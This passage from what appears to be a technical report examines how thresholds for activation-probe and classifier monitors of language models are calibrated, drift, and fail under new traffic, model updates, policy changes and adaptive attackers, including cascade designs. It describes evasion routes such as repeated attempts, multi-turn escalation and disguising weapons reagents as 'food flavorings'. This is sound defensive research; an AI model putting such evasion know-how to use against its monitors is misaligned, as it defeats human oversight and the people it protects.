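The conformal guarantee assumes the calibration and live exchanges are exchangeable, meaning any order of the combined list is equally likely. This assumption fails if live traffic has changed since the operator collected the sample. Gao points out that the 95% confidence version needs a stronger assumption, that the exchanges are drawn independently from one distribution.

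Gao's test on AI agents that read malicious instructions shows what can happen when the calibration and test data come from different distributions. With 100 benign calibration cases, Gao chose a threshold whose FPR should have been below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test data, the activation probe flagged 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result this bad had a 0.17% chance of occurring if both sets came from the same distribution, so they probably did not.

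The guarantee also covers only one threshold at a time. An operator who sets 20 thresholds, each with 95% confidence, should expect up to one, on average, to exceed its budget. Because the calibration set contains no attacks, the guarantee does not cover recall.

### Calibrating a threshold or a probability

"Calibration" can also mean that scores match probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of exchanges with a score of 0.3 are harmful. The quantile procedure does not achieve this or need it, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

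*ConformalGuard* (2026) makes this distinction for language models that detect phishing. Its method compares each new message with confirmed legitimate ones. For a monitor where higher scores are more suspicious, the result is a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of benign calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

A p-value of 0.0005 means that about one benign exchange in 2,000 scores this high, not that the exchange has a 0.05% chance of being benign. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 98% of the exchanges that passed such a test were benign.

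An operator with a fixed false-positive budget therefore needs only the threshold. Applying the cost rules described earlier requires probabilities, which also help combine the monitor's score with other evidence, such as an account's history.

Checking probabilities takes far more labelled data. Suppose the operator wants to act when the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. To confirm that figure to within about 10%, reviewers would have to label about a million exchanges with that score, because they need to find 100 harmful ones.

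### Different test data and 100 random seeds

A threshold tends to look better on the data used to set it than on new data, so a fair test needs separate data. Kramár and colleagues went further and tested on a different kind of traffic. The ordinary prompts in their validation set, which helped set the threshold, were unrelated to coding, while those in their test set were all about coding.

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of 33,132 short test prompts, or about 230, so sampling error is small. The result shows how the threshold performs on a type of prompt that was not used to set it, which is useful to a company whose users keep sending new kinds of prompts. But the 0.7% reflects both any flaw in the original threshold and the effect of the new topic. A second test set from the same source as the validation data would separate the two.

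The validation data were also limited. If they contained only the 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attacks, catching one more attack offset 1.7 more false flags under Google's weights, so a handful of prompts could determine the threshold.

Choosing among probes adds another source of error. For each design, the researchers kept whichever of the 100 random seeds did best on the validation data, and some of the winner's advantage will be luck. If 100 equally good probes each had a true FPR of 0.05% and were each tested on a separate set of 10,000 benign exchanges, there would be a 98% chance that at least one raised no more than one alarm, and about a 49% chance that at least one raised none. An operator who picked the probe with the fewest alarms would then estimate its FPR at a fifth of the true value, or zero. Probes tested on the same exchanges make overlapping mistakes, so the effect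 is smaller in practice, but the operator should still measure the winner's FPR on fresh data.

On Google's test data, the chosen seed's weighted error was 0.8 percentage points lower than the median seed's, on average across designs. A few designs account for most of that improvement, and the median improvement was 0.3 points. For one design, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed. The difference between the best design and the mean linear probe was more than 13 times the median improvement from choosing a seed.

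The paper's error bars for a single monitor cover only one kind of uncertainty. A probe's error bars show how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds, while those for an external classifier, which has no seeds, show the sampling error of the test set. Only the error bars for a probe and a classifier used together include both kinds.

### Anthropic's thresholds on WildChat

Anthropic's published figures allow a rare comparison between a calibration set and production. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, to calibrate three systems made of external classifiers, which they built before their system with a probe.

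| System | Setting on WildChat | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

The production figures come from the first week after each system's deployment. All are below 0.1%, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic, these thresholds were higher than necessary and probably let through some attacks that lower ones would have stopped. The first two systems had the same nominal setting, but one refused almost twice as much traffic as the other. Researchers can use WildChat to compare classifiers at a common setting, but it did not predict how many requests each system would refuse.

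The paper does not give enough detail to explain the gap. Production traffic may contain fewer conversations that resemble weapons research. The units may also differ, because the production figures are for queries, while the WildChat figure could be for whole conversations. If conversations averaged 2.5 exchanges and none had more than one flag, flagging 0.1% of conversations would mean flagging 0.04% of exchanges.

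For the system with two classifiers, the paper does not specify whether the 0.1% applies to each classifier or to both together. If it applies to each, the pair could refuse up to 0.2% of WildChat. In the two-stage system, the second stage runs only on what the first flagged, so the whole system refuses at most 0.1% of WildChat and possibly much less.

Sampling error could also matter, depending on how many conversations the researchers used, which the paper does not report. With 10,000 conversations, ten flags would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.184%, which includes the first system's production rate but not the other two systems' rates. With several hundred thousand, sampling error would be negligible.

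The researchers variously call the 0.1% a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false positive rate. These are the same only if WildChat contains no harmful exchanges of the kind the classifiers detect. They also do not state whether the deployed thresholds were the ones set on WildChat, or how Anthropic chose the final threshold for the later system, which uses a probe and flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow deployment.

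### Shadow deployment

An operator who runs the monitor on the service's own traffic doesn't have to guess how a public dataset compares with it. At 10 million exchanges a day, a flag rate of 0.05% produces 5,000 flags, with a standard error of about 1.4% of that count if the flags are independent. If the rate is not what the operator intended, they can set a new threshold from a quantile of this traffic's scores and check it on the following week's traffic.

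Reviewers can estimate the FPR from the flag rate by reading a random sample of the flags. If 360 of 400 sampled flags are false, about 90% of all flags are false, so a flag rate of 0.05% implies an FPR of about 0.045%. Estimating recall still requires attack data.

Users may behave differently once the monitor starts blocking. Someone whose benign request is blocked may rephrase it and trigger another flag, so the refusal rate could exceed the flag rate measured in shadow deployment. A blocked attacker will try something else, whereas in shadow deployment the first attempt may succeed, leaving the attacker no reason to adapt. If an older monitor stays on to protect the service during shadow deployment, it cuts off some responses before the new monitor finishes scoring them, which makes the new monitor's flag rate look too low.

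The software can also distort the result. In Khatri's library, a probe that only observes receives activations through a queue of limited length, and the operator chooses what happens when the queue is full. If the operator chooses to drop activations, the probe may never score the token that would have caused a flag, so the operator should record how many tokens went unscored.

A shadow deployment has to last long enough to include weekly patterns, and even a month of traffic may not be typical. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, when many offices and universities close for part of the month.

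## When live traffic differs from the calibration data

A threshold set for a 0.05% false positive rate produces that rate only while live benign exchanges get scores similar to those in the calibration set. If a company launches a coding agent, rewrites its usage policy or updates the monitored model, the same threshold may flag many more legitimate users or miss most attacks. A new threshold fixes some of these failures, but others require a new probe.

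| What changes | FPR at the old threshold | Recall at the old threshold | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common misuse is | Same | Same | A new threshold, if the operator weighs costs |
| The benign traffic | Changes | Same | A new threshold, often with lower recall |
| The policy on what is harmful | Changes | Changes | New labels and usually retraining |
| The monitored model | Changes | Changes | A new threshold, sometimes retraining |
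| Attackers' behaviour | Same | Falls | Retraining on the new attacks |

### A new base rate

Suppose misuse rises from 1 exchange in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but harmful and benign exchanges each look the same as before. Recall and FPR do not change, so an operator with a fixed FPR budget can keep the same threshold.

An operator who weighs costs should lower it. If the base rate goes from $π$ to $π'$, the odds that an exchange with a given score is harmful grow by a factor of

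$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

and the evidence needed for a flag shrinks by the same factor. If the probe's logits are accurate log-odds for the mixture it was trained on, the logit threshold $z_τ$ becomes

$$z'_\tau = z_\tau - \ln k$$

Here $k$ is about 10 and $\ln k$ is about 2.3, so a score threshold of 0.91 drops to 0.5. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, credit Saerens and colleagues with adjusting a classifier's outputs to a new base rate, and Lipton and colleagues with using a classifier's predictions to detect and correct for a change in base rate.

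The operator can estimate the new base rate by rearranging the earlier formula for the flag rate $F$:

$$\pi' = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

With 90% recall and an FPR of 0.05%, a flag rate of 0.059% implies that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

This estimate is valid only if $r$ and $f$ have not changed. Suppose misuse stays at 1 in 100,000 but a new product's benign traffic doubles the FPR to 0.1%. The formula then estimates misuse at about 1 in 1,800, which is 57 times too high, and the correction lowers the logit threshold by 4. This adds false alarms when there are already too many. Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. If they cut recall from 90% to 45%, the flag rate falls slightly, the estimated base rate halves, and the operator raises the threshold and misses even more misuse.

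A new policy or a new model also invalidates the old $r$ and $f$. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that when the prompts changed, the base rate explained only part of the change in threshold, even though the definition of harm stayed the same.

### Shifted scores and lost order

Whether a new threshold can help depends on how well the scores still rank harmful exchanges above benign ones. Suppose a probe's logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and with a mean of 0 for benign exchanges and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign exchanges and catches 95% of harmful ones.

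| Change in logits | FPR at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Recall with FPR reset to 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 95% | 0.998 |
| All rise by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Only benign ones rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Harmful ones fall by 3 | 1% | 9% | 9% | 0.76 |

If all the logits rise by 1, raising the threshold by 1 restores the original FPR and recall. This shift doesn't change AUROC, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would miss the ninefold increase in false alarms at the old threshold. If only the benign logits rise, a higher threshold restores the FPR but lowers recall by 20 points. If the harmful logits fall by 3, no threshold is good enough, because catching 95% of harmful exchanges would mean flagging 74% of benign ones.

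*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports both kinds of failure on one family of jailbreaks. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, had an AUROC of 0.942 on this family when it monitored Llama 2. It caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, but every attack at one that flagged 7.6%. A linear probe on Llama 3 needs retraining, because its AUROC on the same family was 0.586, little better than guessing, and it caught none of the attacks at either a 1% or a 5% budget.

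More calibration data doesn't fix a monitor that scores some harmful cases lower than harmless ones. In Gao's tests on AI agents, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of harmful cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Gao later set aside more data for calibration, but performance still fell short of the required level.

### New benign traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows results for a linear probe on four models. Attack figures are averages over twelve jailbreak families.

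| Monitored model | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly thresholds flagged two to four times as many real users' prompts as intended. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but the observed rates were higher. New thresholds set on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts brought the FPR back to roughly 3% to 5%, but average recall fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high recall under the Dolly thresholds had come partly from flagging too many benign prompts. With a 1% FPR budget, the probe caught only 19% to 42% of attacks.

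Dolly was an especially poor choice for calibration because other Dolly prompts were among the probe's benign training examples. The probe had learned to give this kind of prompt low scores, so the threshold was too low for any other kind. Thresholds transferred better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real users' prompts.

Unrepresentative calibration data can also make a threshold too high. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a threshold set on benign prompts kept its false positive rate on similar data. When the benign prompts changed, the same method caught only 3% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak dataset, while a threshold chosen using the test data caught 25%.

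### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on prompts from the same datasets that supplied its training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out with a threshold of 0.5, and repeated this for each dataset.

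On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they came from different ones, a gap of 8.4 points. On three other models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. At the fixed threshold, results varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly's benign instructions but 17.4% of emails from the Enron archive. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

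The overall AUROC of 0.912 reflects both shifts in scores between datasets and failures to rank malicious prompts above benign ones, because it compares malicious prompts from one dataset with benign prompts from another. Fomin also calculated a separate AUROC for each dataset that contains both kinds of prompt. These ranged from 0.994, where malicious prompts almost always scored above benign ones, to 0.655 on BIPIA, another collection of hidden instructions, where they often did not.

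The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Fomin chose it by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so it depends on the share of malicious prompts. In BIPIA that share is 95%, so flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 0.98. BIPIA's best threshold of 0.01 mostly reflects this mix and would be useless on live traffic, where misuse is rare. When Fomin instead set the threshold to flag 0.4% of prompts in the all-benign datasets, the probe caught 11.5% to 45.8% of attacks, depending on the category.

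Part of the problem is that six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving datasets equal weight or removing the activation directions that best distinguished them, but none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

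Live traffic doesn't divide so neatly by source, and Fomin notes that the test may underestimate or overestimate a probe's performance on any particular service. It is still an easy way to check whether a probe depends on the style of its training data.

### Why probes fail to generalise

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what such probes learn. They trained each classifier on the last token's activations from one benign and one malicious dataset. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench.

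The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased the prompts, the probes classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The form of a request evidently affected the results more than its meaning. Individual words also had an effect, and the probes classed 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process as malicious.

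These training sets are unusually narrow, and a probe trained with hard negatives should do better. Kramár and colleagues included hard negatives in training, and their selected probe flagged 6.71% of new ones. We also can't tell from the HarmBench result whether the threshold or the ranking was bad, because every prompt in that test is harmful.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a probe can rank examples less accurately when the data changes. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. They then trained new probes on examples from each test set, using 100 activation directions taken from the original training data. These probes had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950.

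The activations therefore still contained most of the necessary information, but the original probe had weighted it wrongly. Changing the threshold cannot correct those weights. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found something similar for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes performed worse on new kinds of task, but linear probes trained on each kind still worked well.

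### A new version of the monitored model

An update to the monitored model changes the activations even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on one version of an open model, set their thresholds for a 1% FPR, and ran the unchanged probes on the next version. In 18 such comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

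Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to the instruction-following version produced the largest increase in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-following model, the FPR instead fell by about 95% and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. After the second change, an operator would have received fewer complaints from users but missed more than twice as many harmful prompts.

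Turning a base model into an assistant changes it much more than most routine updates do. Four later training steps on models that already followed instructions changed the false positive rate by less than a quarter.

Because the ranking was preserved, a new threshold was enough to restore the FPR. Shire and Kim ran the stored benign prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the same quantile of the new scores, which returned the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Recalibrating this way needs no new labels, so an operator can do it before releasing an update, but it assumes that the stored prompts still resemble live traffic.

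They also tested a quick check that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update. If the scores follow a bell curve, the new FPR is approximately

$$f' \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right)$$

where $μ'$ and $σ'$ are the new mean and standard deviation, $τ$ is the threshold on the same scale, and $Φ$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For example, if the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, a threshold of 2.33 flags about 4.8% instead of 1%.

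Across many layers of the models, the quick check detected 91.8% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and raised false alarms in 10.2% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected more of these cases than the quick check did, but raised false alarms in nearly half of the others. The quick check would probably be less reliable for a 0.05% budget, because the bell curve would have to be accurate much further into the tail.

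Some updates do damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision did little harm to probes, but fine-tuning often damaged them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning the small model Qwen2.5 3B to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8 to 10 points. After such an update, the operator should compare recall at the new threshold with recall before the update, and retrain the probe if recall has fallen too far.

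### A new policy

When a company changes its definition of harmful use, the scores stay the same but some of the labels change. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 200,000 benign calibration exchanges, which meets its FPR budget of 0.05%, and the company then permits a type of security research that it used to forbid. If the traffic sample also contains 1,000 of these exchanges and the monitor flags 900 of them, the FPR under the new policy is about 0.5%, ten times the budget. To get back to about 100 false flags, the operator would have to raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all the newly permitted exchanges, and the monitor would then miss any forbidden exchanges with similar scores.

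Moving the threshold works only if the new policy keeps the same ranking and changes the cutoff. For instance, an operator might lower the threshold if the policy expands from detailed attack instructions to include general advice, and the probe already scores general advice just below the instructions. A policy that permits one topic and forbids another usually requires new training labels. Anthropic used new labels when it rewrote its biology rules and retrained the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.

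### Google's multi-turn and jailbreak tests

Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on several kinds of prompts they had not used to set its threshold. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same text.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Benign multi-turn security conversations, flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
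| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become openly malicious over several turns. The benign conversations imitate this pattern but never turn malicious. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the paper were multi-turn attacks, which may help explain why the probe missed so many.

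The multi-turn test set has only 320 conversations. The reported percentages imply that the probe flagged 7 of 61 benign conversations and missed 68 of 259 attacks. The 95% interval for the probe's false positive rate is therefore about 6% to 22%, which includes Flash's rate of about 20% (12 of 61). The evidence that Flash misses fewer attacks is stronger, since it missed only 35 of the 259.

The researchers created the known jailbreaks by applying a list of published prompt transformations to the short attacks in their test set. The resulting 17,108 prompts are variations on fewer than a thousand requests, so they provide much less evidence than 17,108 independent attacks would. The low miss rate also applies only to public techniques.

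In the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewriting of an attack as a story could make it harmless. An automatic judge therefore compared the model's response to the rewritten attack with the response of a version of Gemini without safety training to the original request. An attack succeeded only if it got past the monitor and produced a response at least as harmful as the one from the version without safety training.

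Flash missed half as many of these attacks as the probe and flagged fewer ordinary prompts (0.3% against 0.7%), but it flagged more short hard negatives (14.09% against 6.71%). Flash gives only a yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust its threshold to compare the two at the same false positive rate. Lowering the probe's threshold could have caught more attacks, but it would have flagged more than 11.48% of the benign security conversations.

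### Attackers who adapt and try again

A test set measures recall against a fixed collection of attacks, but real attackers keep the approaches that work and abandon the rest, so attacks gradually shift toward ones the monitor is bad at detecting. Benign traffic does not change, so recalibrating on benign data would not reveal the problem. Lowering the threshold may catch some attacks that score just below it. To catch those that score like ordinary conversation, the operator needs to retrain the probe on new examples.

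Even without learning anything, an attacker benefits from trying repeatedly. With recall $r$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts gets through is

$$1-r^n$$

If a monitor has 95% recall, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of evading it at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would require recall of about 99.74% or higher on each attempt. These figures cover only evasion of the monitor, and the model might still refuse to answer.

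Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same prompt usually gives nearly the same score, so an attacker who never varies it may fail 20 times in a row. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 64%. To test whether such feedback helps, Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten turns on each of 100 harmful requests and told it after each turn whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first turn independently. When the attacker also saw successes and failures from other runs, it did only slightly better than repetition. The study tested one automated attacker, so it doesn't show how well skilled people would do.

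Repeated failures leave evidence, since at 95% recall an attacker collects 19 flags on average before the first success. If the operator suspends an account after six flags, the chance that an attempt gets through before the suspension falls from 64% to 26%. The attacker can avoid this limit by using several accounts, so the operator also has to look for accounts that act together.

Retraining on newly discovered attacks can reduce detection of other attacks, so its effects need testing. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference examples with examples of the jailbreak family it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the target family fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. The researchers recalibrated the threshold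 each time, so the losses came from changes in the scores.

### Watching for drift

Without labels, an operator can track the flag rate and the distribution of scores, and should do so separately for each product, language and model version. Suppose 9.9 million chat exchanges a day have a flag rate of 0.05%, and a new coding agent adds 100,000 exchanges a day with a flag rate of 1%. The overall rate rises only to about 0.06%, as it would have with a tenfold increase in misuse in the earlier example, but the separate rates show that the extra flags come from the coding agent.

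The separate rates do not show whether the agent's users are attacking it or writing unusual but legitimate code. The upper end of the score distribution can give earlier warning than the flag rate, because exchanges just below the threshold may become more common before flags do. But a change in scores is not itself an error, and finding the cause requires labels.

Reviewers can settle this by reading a random sample of flags, as in shadow deployment. If 90% of the coding agent's flags are benign, its FPR is about 0.9%, and the operator has reason to set a separate threshold for it or add its traffic to the training data. The sample should cover each product, since a sample of all 5,950 daily flags would be mostly chat.

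Finding missed misuse is much harder. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and 90% recall, about one in a million unflagged exchanges is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of containing any. Finding no misuse in a sample of 3,000 could not rule out nearly 10,000 misses a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges.

Reviewers find more misses if they sample heavily from scores just below the threshold, and they can weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But attacks that the probe scores as ordinary conversation will not fall in that range. A small random sample of all unflagged traffic is still worthwhile because it can reveal a large, unexpected failure. To find rarer failures, the operator needs other sources, such as user reports, paid attackers and a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

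## Two-stage monitors and their thresholds

In a two-stage monitor, or cascade, a second classifier automatically checks every exchange that the probe escalates. A false alarm from the probe then only uses some extra computing time, so the operator can set the probe's threshold much lower than if requests were refused based on the probe alone. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about one exchange in 18, but the full system flagged only about one in 2,000.

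### Why an escalating probe can have a low threshold

The best probe in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% FPR and substantially more at FPRs of 20% to 40%. No operator would refuse a fifth of legitimate requests, but sending that many to another classifier may be practical.

The expected-cost rule shows how far the threshold can drop. Let $r_2$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the second classifier catches among those it receives, $f_2$ the share of benign ones it wrongly flags, and $k$ the cost of running it once. Escalating an exchange that has probability $q$ of being harmful is worthwhile when

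$$q\,r_2\,c_{FN} > k + (1-q)\,f_2\,c_{FP}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, an operator with only a probe should refuse when $q$ exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the operator also has a second classifier that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, and that running it on an exchange is a thousandth as bad as a mistaken refusal. The operator should then escalate when $q$ exceeds about 1 in 820,000. This threshold is below the base rate of 1 in 100,000 in the earlier examples, so the operator should escalate every exchange except those whose scores are at least eight times as common among benign exchanges as among harmful ones.

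The price of computing can change the threshold a lot. If we count the expense of each run as a tenth as bad as a mistaken refusal, the threshold rises to about 1 in 82,000.

### What two stages cost and what they miss

If $C_1$ is the cost of running the probe on one exchange, $C_2$ the cost of running the second classifier, and $e$ the share of exchanges that the probe escalates, the average cost per exchange is

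$$C = C_1 + e\,C_2$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula in their 2025 blog post. They counted only benign exchanges in $e$ because they assumed that harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

The second classifier never sees what the probe lets pass. If the system flags an exchange only when both stages do, then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{FPR} = f_1 f_2$$

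where $r_1$ and $f_1$ are the probe's own recall and FPR. However good the second classifier is, the recall of the pair cannot exceed $r_1$.

The table uses the invented monitor from the start of the report as the first stage, on a service with 10 million exchanges a day. The second classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones.

| Probe threshold | Classifier runs per day | False flags per day | Recall limit | Recall of the pair |
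|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 500 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 100 | 60% | 57% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the probe alone would refuse two million benign requests a day. With a second stage, the same threshold gives the best recall in the table and only 2,000 false flags a day. The real figures would differ, because a stricter probe escalates benign exchanges that look more harmful, and the second classifier would probably flag a larger share of them.

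The limit on recall matters most when attackers adapt, because prompts that reliably keep the probe's score low never reach the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could therefore give attackers a significant advantage. In their tests, putting a moving-average probe in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. They assumed that the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model, so a tenfold saving means escalating at most 9.9% of benign prompts. But the test attacks were written to fool other classifiers, so the result does not show how well the probe would work against attackers who targeted it.

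### How Anthropic set the thresholds of its first cascade

Before adding a probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two external classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks collected in Anthropic's internal red-teaming. They set the second's threshold by refusal rate, so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone.

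The second stage cannot correct a miss by the first, so the first threshold needs high recall. Users experience only the false alarms that survive the second stage, so the second threshold needs to limit refusals. However, choosing the first threshold for recall alone does not limit how much computation the second stage uses. On live traffic, one such threshold sent about 10% of exchanges to the second stage.

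If running the second classifier on an exchange takes one unit of compute, the cascade used an average of $1/3 + 0.10$, or about 0.43 units, per exchange. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so even a threshold that escalated nothing would have saved less than a quarter. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than an earlier system that ran a single classifier on every exchange. Much of that saving came from a newer and better-optimised second-stage model, which alone cut compute threefold.

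### The system for Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the next version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations replaced the first external classifier. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If its score exceeds the first threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

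The external classifier reads the user's input together with the response, because attackers had found ways to disguise one or the other. For example, they had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the response.

The external classifier does not decide alone. The system combines its logit with the probe's and compares the result with a second threshold:

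$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The more suspicious the probe is, the less evidence the classifier has to add. For a final threshold $T$, the system flags the exchange when

$$z_{\text{classifier}} > \frac{T - 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}}{0.45}$$

If $T$ were 0, an exchange with a probe logit of 2 would be flagged only if the classifier logit were above −2.4, and one with a probe logit of 4 only if it were above −4.9. The classifier can still clear an exchange if it is confident enough that the exchange is harmless. The probe's influence depends on how widely each set of logits varies as well as on the weights, so it is not necessarily 55%.

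During the shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of every 10 million exchanges, that is 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags. The second stage cleared the other 545,000, about 99% of what it received. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have interrupted 110 times as many exchanges as refusing only what the full system flagged.

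Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the system, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts flags among all queries.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system cost about 8 times less than the first cascade and about 40 times less than the single classifier. The cost formula gives nearly the same answer for the first comparison. Both cascades have a second stage made from Haiku 4.5, and the probe costs almost nothing, so the ratio is

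$$\frac{1/3 + 0.10}{0.055} \approx 7.9$$

Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0.

The probe takes so little compute that nearly all of the system's compute depends on the first threshold. If a new product doubled the escalation rate to 11%, the compute used for monitoring would also double, even if the number of refusals stayed the same.

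### Why the two kinds of classifier work well together

Requiring both a probe and a classifier to flag an exchange prevents more false alarms when their mistakes overlap less. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of benign exchanges, the classifier wrongly flags 1%, and their mistakes are independent, the combined monitor will wrongly flag only 0.05%. If the classifier's mistakes are all among the probe's, the combined monitor will wrongly flag 1%, the same as the classifier alone.

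The same applies when a system averages scores. Suppose two classifiers' logits have random errors of the same typical size $s$, with correlation $ρ$. The error of their average has a typical size of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the error by only 3%. With a correlation of 0.3, it reduces the error by 19%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on their collection of red-team exchanges, where the probe and the external classifiers tended to make different mistakes. Averaging the probe's logits with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two external classifiers, and took less compute. The probe was trained on labels from another external classifier, so its mistakes probably differ because it reads activations instead of text.

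The comparison favours the ensembles, because the researchers used the test set to choose the weights that let through the fewest attacks for each pair. The advantage is probably small, because each pair had only one weight to tune and equal weights were nearly as good for the pair of the probe and the Haiku classifier.

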